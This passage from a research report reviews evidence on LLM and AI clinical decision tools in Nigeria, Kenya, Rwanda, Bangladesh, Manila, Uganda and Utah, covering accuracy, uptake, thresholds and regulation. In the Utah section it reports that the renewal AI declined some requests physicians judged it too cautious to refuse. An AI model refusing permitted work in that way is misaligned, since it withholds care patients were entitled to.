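The LLM recommended 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5, to judge whether each change would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. It classified 53 per cent as bringing the plan closer, 35 per cent as moving it further away, and the rest as unclear. The workers followed 34 per cent of all the recommendations. Of those they followed, 58 per cent brought the plan closer, only slightly more than the 53 per cent expected if they had chosen at random.

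That average hides large differences between kinds of advice, as the study's counts show:

| Kind of recommendation | Followed when it brought the plan closer | Followed when it moved the plan away |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 52% | 35% |
| Instructions for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| **All** | **37%** | **34%** |

The workers were fairly good at judging advice about drugs and about what to tell the patient. They could hardly judge advice about tests, and more than half of that advice departed from the physician's plan. The most common recommendations were to ask the patient something else or examine something again. Most of these were helpful, but the workers followed fewer than a quarter of them. Going back to ask more questions takes time, and the workers may not have seen the point.

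A worker's review can therefore do harm by blocking good advice, just as a specialist's can. If the workers had followed every recommendation, the average plan would have moved 1.98 steps towards the physician's and 1.32 away, a net gain of 0.66. The average plan actually moved 0.74 steps towards it and 0.44 away, a net gain of 0.30. This count is crude because it weights a reminder to drink water the same as a dangerous prescription. It also doesn't show that workers should always follow the software, since following every recommendation on laboratory tests would have moved their plans further from the physician's.

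The workers liked the tool much more than these results justify. They said it helped them provide better care in 95 per cent of visits, and 17 of the 19 who answered a final survey trusted its advice. Yet 10 of 18 also said it had contained errors. They had reported an error in only 0.5 per cent of visits, perhaps because each report meant extra paperwork. A clinic that judged the tool by its staff's enthusiasm, or by the number of errors they reported, would think it worked better than it did.

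### What the worker didn't notice

The LLM received only what the worker had written. If the worker had missed a symptom, the LLM might have given bad advice for that reason alone. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues kept each worker's plan but replaced the worker's description of the patient with the physician's, then ran the LLM again.

Helpful recommendations about tests rose from 37 to about 47 per 100 patients, and unhelpful ones fell from 49 to about 42. But the advice overall barely changed, and the LLM still made more than one recommendation per patient that pointed away from the physician's plan. The workers' poor observations therefore seem to explain only a small part of the problem. Their true share may be larger, because a physician's notes also leave out things the physician saw.

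The LLM may also have missed most of the workers' mistakes. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary analysis of the same study, found an average of 3.7 differences between a worker's plan and the physician's. The LLM made a relevant suggestion about fewer than 10 per cent of them. The final paper counts recommendations differently and is more favourable to the LLM, so the exact figure is doubtful. But if it is even roughly right, workers who took all the good advice would still have corrected only a few of their mistakes.

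### Fewer errors in Nairobi

Kenya's clinical officers have three years of training and a one-year internship, and they provide most of the country's primary care. Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers AI Consult, an LLM tool that runs in the background of the electronic medical record. When an officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the record to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer has to acknowledge but does not have to follow.

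Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics in early 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The study's figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error, by the panel's standard, fell from about 57 to 49 per cent, which is a worthwhile improvement but still leaves errors in about half of visits.

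Officers needed coaching as well as the software. In the first month, officers with the tool left red warnings unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the warnings. Penda then appointed a respected officer at each clinic to promote the tool, coached people individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20 per cent among officers with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 4 per cent before the coaching, which could be chance, and 13 per cent afterwards.

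The officers also seemed to gain skill rather than lose it by using the tool, at least over these few weeks. The share of visits in which their first entry triggered a red warning fell from 45 to 35 per cent, but hardly changed among officers without the tool.

The benefit to patients is less clear. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those whose officer had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39 per cent of patients answered. Whether patients seek treatment elsewhere may also be a poor measure of good care. Those who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to do so, perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

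The Kano results are a reason for caution about errors that physicians find only by reading notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490. The physicians on the panel agreed only modestly about whether a visit contained an error. GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kind of notes showed a 22 per cent fall in treatment errors, compared with 13 per cent in the panel's ratings. Korom and colleagues accept that GPT-4.1 may have found a larger fall because an LLM had already influenced the notes. OpenAI, which makes both GPT-4.1 and the model behind the tool, funded the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis.

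### A trial that followed the patients

A randomised trial in the same network, published in 2026 and funded by the Gates Foundation, used patients' health as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Researchers telephoned the patients after three and 14 days. Kenyan family physicians then decided whether each patient's treatment had failed, for example because the patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed unexpected hospital care or suffered from a missed diagnosis.

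Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose officer had the tool, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose officer did not. In the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). But the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 45 per cent reduction in the odds to an 8 per cent increase.

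The tool looks slightly harmful in the raw figures and helpful in the adjusted ones, probably because the patients seen with and without it were spread differently across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, 90 saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. If treatment fails more often at some clinics whoever provides it, the raw figures mix up the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool.

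An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Invented example | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 20 of 500 (4.0%) | 48 of 1,500 (3.2%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| **Both clinics together** | **35 of 2,000 (1.8%)** | **52 of 2,000 (2.6%)** |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic but appears to increase them overall, because it was used mostly at the clinic with sicker patients.

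The adjusted figure is therefore the better one, but it doesn't prove that the tool helps. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the agreement between clinics is weaker evidence than it appears.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Its designers had planned for the tool to halve the rate of treatment failure, from 2 per cent to 1. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. Five fewer would be good value from a tool that costs four cents per patient, especially as spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower with it. About 98 per cent of patients avoided treatment failure with or without the tool, so there was little room to improve.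 There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions with the tool and 17 without it. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

As in the earlier studies, the notes improved more clearly than anything else. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74 per cent higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71 per cent higher. But the trial found no clear difference in antibiotic use for fever, incorrect use of malaria drugs, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or the care of malnourished children. Better notes may still lead to small improvements in health that this trial could not detect.

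### The warnings the officers didn't act on

Agweyu and colleagues also asked experts to review 1,000 of the tool's red warnings. The experts rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8 per cent of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2 per cent. But they thought the officer's response was unjustified in 71.6 per cent.

| What the officer did with the advice | Experts thought this justified | Experts thought this unjustified |
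|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 |

In 701 of the 716 unjustified responses, the clinical officer followed only part of the advice or none of it. In the other 15, the officer followed all of it and shouldn't have. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the opposite problem in a Pakistani trial, where deliberately wrong advice misled physicians. The officers' results show that when a tool is usually right, automation bias may be a smaller problem than failing to follow good advice. They don't show that clinical officers are better at resisting bad advice, because the officers rarely received any.

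The experts probably judged some officers too harshly. Like the academic reviewers in Kano, they worked from records, and a record may not show that the patient refused a test or couldn't afford it. Some advice also came too late. Korom and colleagues found that some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had left to collect the medicines. Changing the plan then meant calling the patient back and admitting a mistake. Other warnings were annoying, such as those that flagged treatment as incomplete when the patient needed only a single dose. Still, ignored advice was the main problem unless the experts were wrong about hundreds of cases.

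Ignoring or missing the tool's advice can have very serious consequences. In the first weeks of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red warnings to recheck the infant's breathing and give oxygen. Warnings did not appear reliably on the screen then, and Penda could not determine whether the officer had seen them.

The figures for the Kenyan advice (92 per cent appropriate) and the Nigerian advice (53 per cent helpful) measure different things. The Kenyan experts judged whether advice was safe and appropriate. The Nigerian figure depends on whether the advice matched one physician's decision, which is a harder test because two good doctors often choose different treatments. The Kenyan experts also reviewed only the most serious warnings. Some of the difference may still be real, because Penda spent months adjusting its tool to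 suit its own clinics and staff.

### Why written cases flatter the tools

LLMs do much better when researchers test them on written cases. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda, who have much less training than clinical officers. Five LLMs answered the questions, as did local general practitioners and senior nurses. Senior doctors then scored the answers to 506 of the questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria.

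Every LLM scored higher than the local clinicians. The best, Gemini-2, averaged 4.49 and scored 0.83 points more than the general practitioners. The LLMs did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda, the national language, but those that could answer in it still outscored the clinicians. An LLM's answer cost less than half a cent, while a general practitioner's cost $5.43.

These results suggest the models had enough medical knowledge to help. But the workers had taken a one-day course on how to describe a case fully, including the patient's age, symptoms and history. Nurses then rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions, more than a fifth, because they were inaudible, didn't follow the format or lacked information a clinician would need. In a real clinic, the patients in those rejected questions would still need treatment, and some of their health workers would probably be the ones who most needed help.

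The scoring also favoured the LLMs. The evaluators seemed to prefer their long, structured answers to the clinicians' short ones, and the general practitioners scored only 3.38 for including all the important information. A health worker with a queue of patients might prefer the short answer. In Kano, 8 of 18 workers complained that the LLM was too wordy. Rutunda and colleagues also warn that health workers may not follow the advice, which would limit its benefit to patients.

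Their study also shows that having an expert check every answer would be unrealistic. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, expert review would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the researchers paid their evaluators.

A trial in Pakistan found a large benefit for physicians, who have far more training. According to LUMS, a university in Lahore, 58 physicians averaged 71 per cent for diagnostic reasoning when they could use GPT-4o, and 43 per cent with conventional resources. The result was published in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT and evaluating its answers.

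The Pakistani physicians may have gained more than the Americans tested by Goh and colleagues because they scored much lower without an LLM, though the trials differed in other ways. The Pakistani physicians also had time to read, no patients waiting, and the training to sense which answers were plausible.

In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient, decided which facts matter and written them down, so the LLM starts with good information. In a clinic, the person with the least training has to do all of this before the LLM can help, and this is the step that gave the workers in Kano so much trouble. Written cases also leave out patients who want an antibiotic, cannot pay for a test or have already gone to the pharmacy. An LLM's score on written cases is therefore closer to an upper limit on its contribution in a clinic than to a prediction of it.

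### Would a better model help?

The studies in both countries used models that are now old. According to AEA RCT Registry (2026), the Nigerian tool ran on o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024, and both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o. Today's models are much stronger and would probably recommend fewer useless tests and detect more of the workers' mistakes. This could matter a great deal in Kano, where more than four in ten recommendations didn't bring the plan closer to the physician's and the LLM may have missed most of what was wrong.

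A stronger model would make less difference in Nairobi, where the experts already considered more than nine in ten of the serious warnings appropriate. The tool helped less than it could have because officers acted on too few of those warnings. In 2025, coaching and a faster, better-timed warning helped officers act on more of them without extra medical training.

A stronger model would not necessarily make up for what a worker fails to observe. It could produce better questions, but most of the Nigerian LLM's suggestions about history and examination were already helpful, and workers followed only about a quarter of them. Showing the worker one important question before they write a plan might work better than sending several comments afterwards, but neither country's study tested this.

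The clinics were also unusual. All were private and in or near large cities. Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them regular feedback, and an earlier reminder system without AI had helped raise its adherence to treatment guidelines from 40 per cent to more than 90. The Kano clinics had a physician available by video at all times, and their workers were better trained than most. Those workers said they would have referred 77 per cent of the patients to a physician if they had seen them outside the study. They also knew that nobody would carry out their plans, so they may have taken less care than usual.

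Workers in a rural public clinic might gain more because they start with less support. But they would also have fewer people to coach them, and nobody nearby to take the patients they want to refer. Sautmann and colleagues point out that many front-line providers keep no medical records, so a tool that comments on written notes would have no input.

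## What happens when no clinician checks the output?

The health workers in Kano and Nairobi could at least compare the LLM's advice with the patient in front of them. In autonomous use, nobody with clinical training makes that comparison. The person who receives the result, often the patient, acts on it without being able to tell whether it is right. Developers have tried autonomous use for tasks ranging from answering a single question about the retina to answering anything the public asks a chatbot, and the evidence is best for the narrowest tasks.

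### One question about the retina

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in 2018, determines only whether a person with diabetes has more-than-mild retinopathy. In the trial of 900 primary care patients that led to authorization, its sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and its specificity 90.7 per cent. It could grade the images of 96.1 per cent of patients, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. The FDA cleared a second system, EyeArt, in 2020. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that IDx-DR is now in more than 1,000 clinics, by its maker's count.

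The best trial of IDx-DR in a poor country took place at a non-profit eye hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, where far more patients arrive than its three retina specialists can see. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which tested whether the software could shorten the queue. The camera operators took an online course and then had hands-on training, which the manufacturers' staff gave remotely. The software told them which two pictures to take and when to retake one. After about ten minutes of photography, it gave one of three results: disease that needs a specialist, no such disease (with a new test in 12 months), or pictures too poor to read.

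The software can be used for only some patients. The trial left out anyone who was under 22, already had a diagnosis of retinopathy, had blurred vision or had undergone retinal surgery. Fewer than half of the clinic's diabetes patients qualified (993 of 2,109), and the rest still needed a specialist.

Abramoff and colleagues randomised days rather than patients. On 54 days every patient saw a specialist, whatever the software found. On the other 51 days, patients with a clear result went home without seeing one, and 331 of 494 (67 per cent) did so. On those days the clinic completed 1.59 diabetes visits per specialist hour, compared with 1.14 on ordinary days, a gain of 40 per cent. Other patients with diabetes filled the freed places.

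The shorter queue did not lead to more treatment, at least during the trial. The specialists scheduled about as many eye treatments per day with the software (0.61) as without it (0.70). The researchers did not measure whether more people kept their sight. At least one of them was affiliated with the software's maker.

Compared with a human grader, the software had a sensitivity of 93.9 per cent and a specificity of 84.0 per cent. At those rates, about 12 of the 652 people it cleared in the whole trial would have had disease that needed a specialist, and about 120 of the 307 it flagged would not. The false alarms did little harm because the specialist was in the same building. To guard against missed cases, the hospital advised everyone it sent home to have a general eye examination within three months instead of the usual 12. A village clinic could not easily provide an on-site specialist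 or the earlier examination.

Leaving out the human reader also lets patients get their result while they are still in the clinic, a benefit that accuracy figures don't show. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* summarises a randomised trial in Rwanda of 275 people whom software had flagged for referral. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5 per cent went to the referral appointment, compared with 39.6 per cent of those who waited for a human to grade their pictures. The difference was only just statistically significant, and nearly half of the first group still didn't go, but the result suggests that slow expert review can lead some patients to miss treatment.

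Removing the clinician makes errors harder to notice. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that it also ends the steady supply of corrections that a developer could learn from. A patient whom the software wrongly clears will probably find out only when their sight gets worse, perhaps years later and at a different hospital.

### Choosing a score for tuberculosis

Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis has the clearest official approval to work without a human reader. WHO (2021) advised that screening programmes may use it in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, and WHO (2025) kept that advice. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence.

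WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that many places have nobody trained to read X-rays, and that trained readers often disagree. WHO's expert panel looked at three products, each set to catch 90 per cent of tuberculosis cases, and found that their accuracy overlapped with that of human readers in the same studies. The panel added that in many clinics the person reading the X-ray is a general practitioner with no radiology training, so comparing the software with skilled readers may underrate it.

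The advice covers only tuberculosis of the lungs, and only digital X-rays taken from the front or back. The software cannot detect other lung diseases, so a patient with lung cancer could get a reassuring result. In June 2025 WHO approved six products, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). Anyone who screens positive should still have a confirmatory test before starting treatment.

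That laboratory test is an important safeguard because the software decides only who gets it. A radiographer takes the X-ray, and the software scores it, usually from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. People whose score is above a threshold give a sputum sample for the test, often Xpert, which looks for the bacterium's DNA. The laboratory corrects most of the software's false alarms, but a missed case goes uncorrected unless the person also has symptoms.

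The programme has to choose the threshold. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how Médecins Sans Frontières chose one in Tondo, a crowded and very poor district of Manila, where it screened people using an X-ray machine on a truck.

The team based its starting threshold on its radiologists' past decisions. Before the software arrived, the radiologists had sent 224 of 641 people, or 35 per cent, for a sputum test. The team ran the software on the same 641 X-rays and ranked the scores from highest to lowest. The 224th score was 27, so a threshold of 27 would have given the same referral rate. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.

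Next, the team worked out that the laboratory could handle 30 referrals a day. The truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35 per cent of them. In the first two weeks it referred 37.5 per cent, so the team raised the threshold to 28.

After nearly eight months the team had enough results to see what the lowest scores were worth. Among people who scored from 28 to 31, only 1.5 per cent of tests were positive, compared with 3.5 per cent among those who scored from 32 to 35. The team raised the threshold again, to 32. Its data show what each choice would have meant for the people tested up to then:

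| Threshold | Sputum tests | Tuberculosis cases found | Cases lost compared with a threshold of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 26 |
| 60 (the maker's advice) | 639 | 252 | 88 |

The maker's recommended threshold would have missed a quarter of these cases. Lowering it from 60 to 32 takes about 15 extra tests for each extra case found, which is few for a disease that kills and spreads. Lowering it further, to 28, takes about 57 tests for each extra case. A richer programme might reasonably pay for those too, so the right threshold depends on the laboratory's budget as well as the software.

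The true number of missed cases is higher than the table shows at every threshold, because people who scored below 28 generally had a test only if they had symptoms. The software was also not used fully autonomously at Tondo. One staff member felt lucky that a radiologist could still look at an X-ray, disagree with the software and refer the patient anyway.

A much larger study in Uganda shows how uncertain the number of missed cases can be. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people, most of whom had no cough, in tents near clinics, markets and bus stops. For most of the study they asked for sputum from anyone who scored at least 0.1 out of 1, which left 83 per cent of people untested. The software's sensitivity depends on how many of those untested people had tuberculosis:

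| Threshold | Sensitivity if 1 in 1,000 untested people had tuberculosis | Sensitivity if 3 in 1,000 did | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the maker's advice) | 79.1% | 65.6% | 94.8% |
| 0.1 | 89.9% | 74.5% | about 84% |

Sung and colleagues consider the first assumption more likely because it fits another Ugandan study that tested everybody. But the gap between the two assumptions is as large as that between the two thresholds. Unless a programme tests a sample of the people it clears, its staff cannot know how many cases it misses.

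The same score can also indicate different risks for different people. In Uganda, a man under 40 had a 2 per cent chance of a positive sputum test at a score of 0.47, while a woman of 40 or over had the same chance only at 0.89. Older people have more lung damage from other causes, and tuberculosis was about four times as common in men. Setting separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity only from 75.0 to 76.9 per cent at the same specificity. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* adds that people who have had tuberculosis before may get more false positives, while in people with HIV the disease may look unusual on an X-ray and be easier to miss.

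Accuracy also varies with the purpose of the X-ray. WHO distinguishes screening, in which fewer than 5 per cent of people usually have tuberculosis, from triage of patients who come to a clinic feeling ill, of whom 10 to 20 per cent may have it. People whose tuberculosis is found by screening tend to be at an earlier stage, with fainter signs, so a threshold that works in a hospital may miss too many cases when people are screened in a market.

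A software update can make a well-chosen threshold wrong. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against tuberculosis, gives preliminary figures for two versions of the product that the Manila team used. At a threshold score of 50, version 6 caught 97 per cent of cases and avoided 30 per cent of laboratory tests, while version 7 caught 90 per cent and avoided 52 per cent. Version 7 was the better product overall, but a clinic that installed it and kept the threshold at 50 would have missed more patients. The Partnership lists "set and forget" as one of four ways to choose a threshold, and these figures are a good reason to avoid it.

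### Ultrasound without a sonographer

Developers have used "blind sweeps" to get round an obstacle to autonomous ultrasound, which is that taking the picture needs as much skill as reading it. A sonographer normally has to find the right view of a moving fetus before measuring anything. In a blind sweep, someone moves the probe across the abdomen along fixed lines without looking for a particular view, and the software works from the whole recording.

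In *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age From Blind Ultrasound Sweeps*, Stringer and colleagues (2024) tested software that estimates how far along a pregnancy is from sweeps done by people with no training in ultrasound. The study covered 400 pregnancies in Lusaka, Zambia, and Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Between 14 and 27 weeks, the software's estimates were off by 3.2 days on average, compared with 3.0 days for trained sonographers using a much better machine. The results were similar in both cities.

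This is impressive, and useful where women first see a midwife halfway through pregnancy, since a nurse who doesn't know how far along a woman is can't tell whether labour has come too early. But the tool replaces only one part of an ordinary scan. The study included only single pregnancies with no known abnormality, so it does not show that a novice using the tool could find twins or a badly placed placenta.

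Finding such problems would help only if somebody could act on them. An obstetrician who worked in rural Cambodia describes in Think Global Health a woman who developed a large swelling soon after giving birth. The staff thought the swelling was a second baby, but it was a growing pool of blood. A colleague tried for more than two hours to stop the bleeding before calling for help, and the woman nearly died. The obstetrician argues that no triage software would have changed this, because the hospital had never made clear who should call whom in an emergency. An alert might have helped the staff recognise the bleeding sooner, but the two-hour delay came after they knew about it.

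### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah agreed to let an AI system from Doctronic, a company, renew prescriptions. Patients operate the system themselves. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), they confirm that they are in Utah, name the drug and a pharmacy, upload an identity document and a selfie, and pay $4. The AI gathers information from them, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor.

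The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and only if a clinician has already prescribed them. The AI can't start or change a treatment or renew a controlled drug, and Doctronic excluded injectable drugs.

Doctronic plans to reduce physician review in stages. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says that physicians will review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, then for 10 per cent of cases, and later for a random sample. Seven months after the launch, doctors were still reviewing the renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The results so far therefore show what the AI would have done alone, but not how patients fare without a doctor's review.

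In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72 per cent of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. For the remaining 9 per cent, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. One or the other approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. The second physician saw only cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The AI declined to renew the other 28 per cent of requests, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31 per cent of those.

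Out of every 100 requests, the AI alone would have renewed about six on which the first doctor wanted more information, including two that neither doctor approved. It would have held up about nine that a doctor would have allowed. These results are a reasonable start for a cautious system, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Utah has since begun an independent review.

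A more basic problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician would not have known about it either, and the two would have agreed. The same weakness made the health workers' notes in Kano look better than their care. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe, and that a refill request may be a chance to notice a patient is getting worse.

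Whether the AI should have access to patients' medical records is therefore an important question. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses this by comparing the information available to the AI with what clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. This is fairer than comparing the AI with a doctor who has the full record and half an hour to read it, since a busy practice may renew a prescription after very little review.

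After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also reports that outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, and acknowledges that there is no robust evidence of benefit yet. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's immediate suspension.

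Utah has since gone further. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne. The service costs $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. Writing a first prescription is a much wider task than renewing one, because no clinician has yet diagnosed the patient or decided that the drug suits them.

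### Anyone with a question

The most common autonomous use, which needs no pilot or approval, is people asking a general chatbot about their symptoms and deciding for themselves what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports the largest experiment on how well this works. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three LLMs, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

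| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the LLMs | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used the LLMs did no better on either question than those who didn't. Many left out important details, and when the LLM's answer included the right condition, they often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. The models could supply the medical information, but users with no medical training had to decide which details to enter and which part of the answer to believe.

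The table also shows a weakness in the LLMs themselves, which on their own chose the right course of action only slightly more than half the time. For a worried person at home, knowing what to do matters more than knowing the name of the disease. Both problems may have shrunk, since the experiment used models from 2024 and today's are much stronger. A chatbot that asked good questions before answering could make up for some of what users leave out. The participants were also reading about invented patients, and people probably describe their own pain more fully than someone else's.

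### What the successful cases share

In retinal screening, tuberculosis screening and pregnancy dating, the software handles one question with a short list of possible answers, so researchers can count its errors in advance. They could not do that for everything a person might ask a chatbot.

They also control what goes into the software. In Rangpur, the operator did not have to judge whether a picture was good enough, because the software prompted for another or stopped if it was not. A blind sweep follows the same lines on every patient. In Utah and in the chatbot experiment, the input was whatever the patient thought to mention, and the software could not reliably detect when something was missing.

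A threshold suited to local conditions is the part most often missing. The Manila team adjusted its threshold, but the retinal software used in Bangladesh came with its settings already fixed. Its specificity there was 84.0 per cent, compared with 90.7 per cent in the American trial. The two trials judged the software by different standards, so the drop may not be real. If it is, more patients would be wrongly referred, and those at remote clinics would travel far to see a specialist unnecessarily.

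Finally, somebody has to be able to help the people the software flags. The patients in Rangpur walked down a corridor to a specialist, and those in Manila gave a sputum sample on the spot. Such systems can work without a clinician at the first step because an expert or a laboratory is still involved later, when there are fewer patients to assess. A clinic with nowhere to refer patients would get much less from the same software.

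### Better than what?

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what care the patient would get otherwise. Price warns against the "Nirvana fallacy". The term goes back to the economist Harold Demsetz, who in 1969 criticised comparing real institutions with an ideal instead of with each other. In medicine, the mistake is to reject an imperfect tool because a good doctor would do better, even though the patient will never see one.

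Suppose 100 of 1,000 villagers have a curable disease. The software has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, while a trained nurse would achieve 90 and 95 per cent.

| Invented example | Sick people found | Sick people missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Software alone | 80 | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Trained nurse | 90 | 10 | 45 | 55 |

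The software makes the same 110 errors regardless of what care is already available. In a village with no screening, it finds 80 people who would otherwise have gone untreated. But using it to replace a nurse who can see everyone would leave ten more people untreated and send 45 more on a wasted journey. If the nurse has time for only 300 of the 1,000 villagers, she finds about 27 sick people, and the software is again far better than the existing care.

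The last column shows why a simple count of errors is misleading. Doing nothing produces fewer errors than the software, but 90 of the software's 110 errors are false alarms, and a false alarm is usually less serious than an untreated disease.

Software is not automatically better than no care, because false positives can lead to serious harm. Suppose instead that only 20 of the 1,000 villagers are sick, and that everyone who tests positive is given a drug. The drug saves half of the sick people who take it but seriously injures one in ten of the healthy people who do. The software finds 16 of the sick people, and the drug saves eight of them. But 98 healthy people also get the drug, and it seriously injures about ten. This village would be better off without the software unless a second test could confirm positive results before treatment, as the sputum test does for tuberculosis.

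Many people will dislike this reasoning because it seems to allow a lower standard for poorer patients. If software only has to beat what people have now, a government is allowed to install worse software in the districts it has neglected most. It could also use the software as an excuse never to send a nurse. The village would then gain 80 treated patients this year but lose the chance of 90 in every later year.

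The danger is real, but refusing the software would not provide a nurse. In the first example, 80 villagers would go untreated to uphold a standard that nobody is offering them. The best-tested tools also don't rely on a lower standard. WHO's panel compared the tuberculosis software with human readers, rather than with no reader at all. Stringer and colleagues compared novices with trained sonographers, and American clinics use the same retinal software as the hospital in Rangpur.

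Tailoring software perfectly to each place could create its own double standard. Price points out that software trained only in rural Indian health centres would give patients there realistic but less expert advice, while patients in Boston benefited from the best specialists.

The objection is most convincing when the real alternative to the software is another form of care. Africa has many unemployed health workers as well as shortages. If a health ministry could hire one of them for what the software, camera and internet connection cost, the software should have to do better than that worker.

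## What do laws and regulators assume about the reviewer?

WHO approved the tuberculosis software to work without a human reader, but few rules on medical AI allow this. Most, including WHO's own general principles, assume that a competent person will check the output before anyone acts on it. A clinic with no such person can break the rule, go without the tool, or have somebody approve advice they can't judge. The outcome depends largely on whether the rule applies to the developer or the clinic.

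### The American exemption

In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device, and the FDA usually reviews it before sale. Congress has exempted some clinical decision support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and laboratory results. It must advise health professionals, not patients. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

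The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software and which patients the data came from. They should also report how well the software works for different groups and point out anything missing from a patient's record. The reviewer can then judge whether the data represent the patients they treat. In effect, the FDA relies on the reviewer to detect contextual bias by reading about the software.

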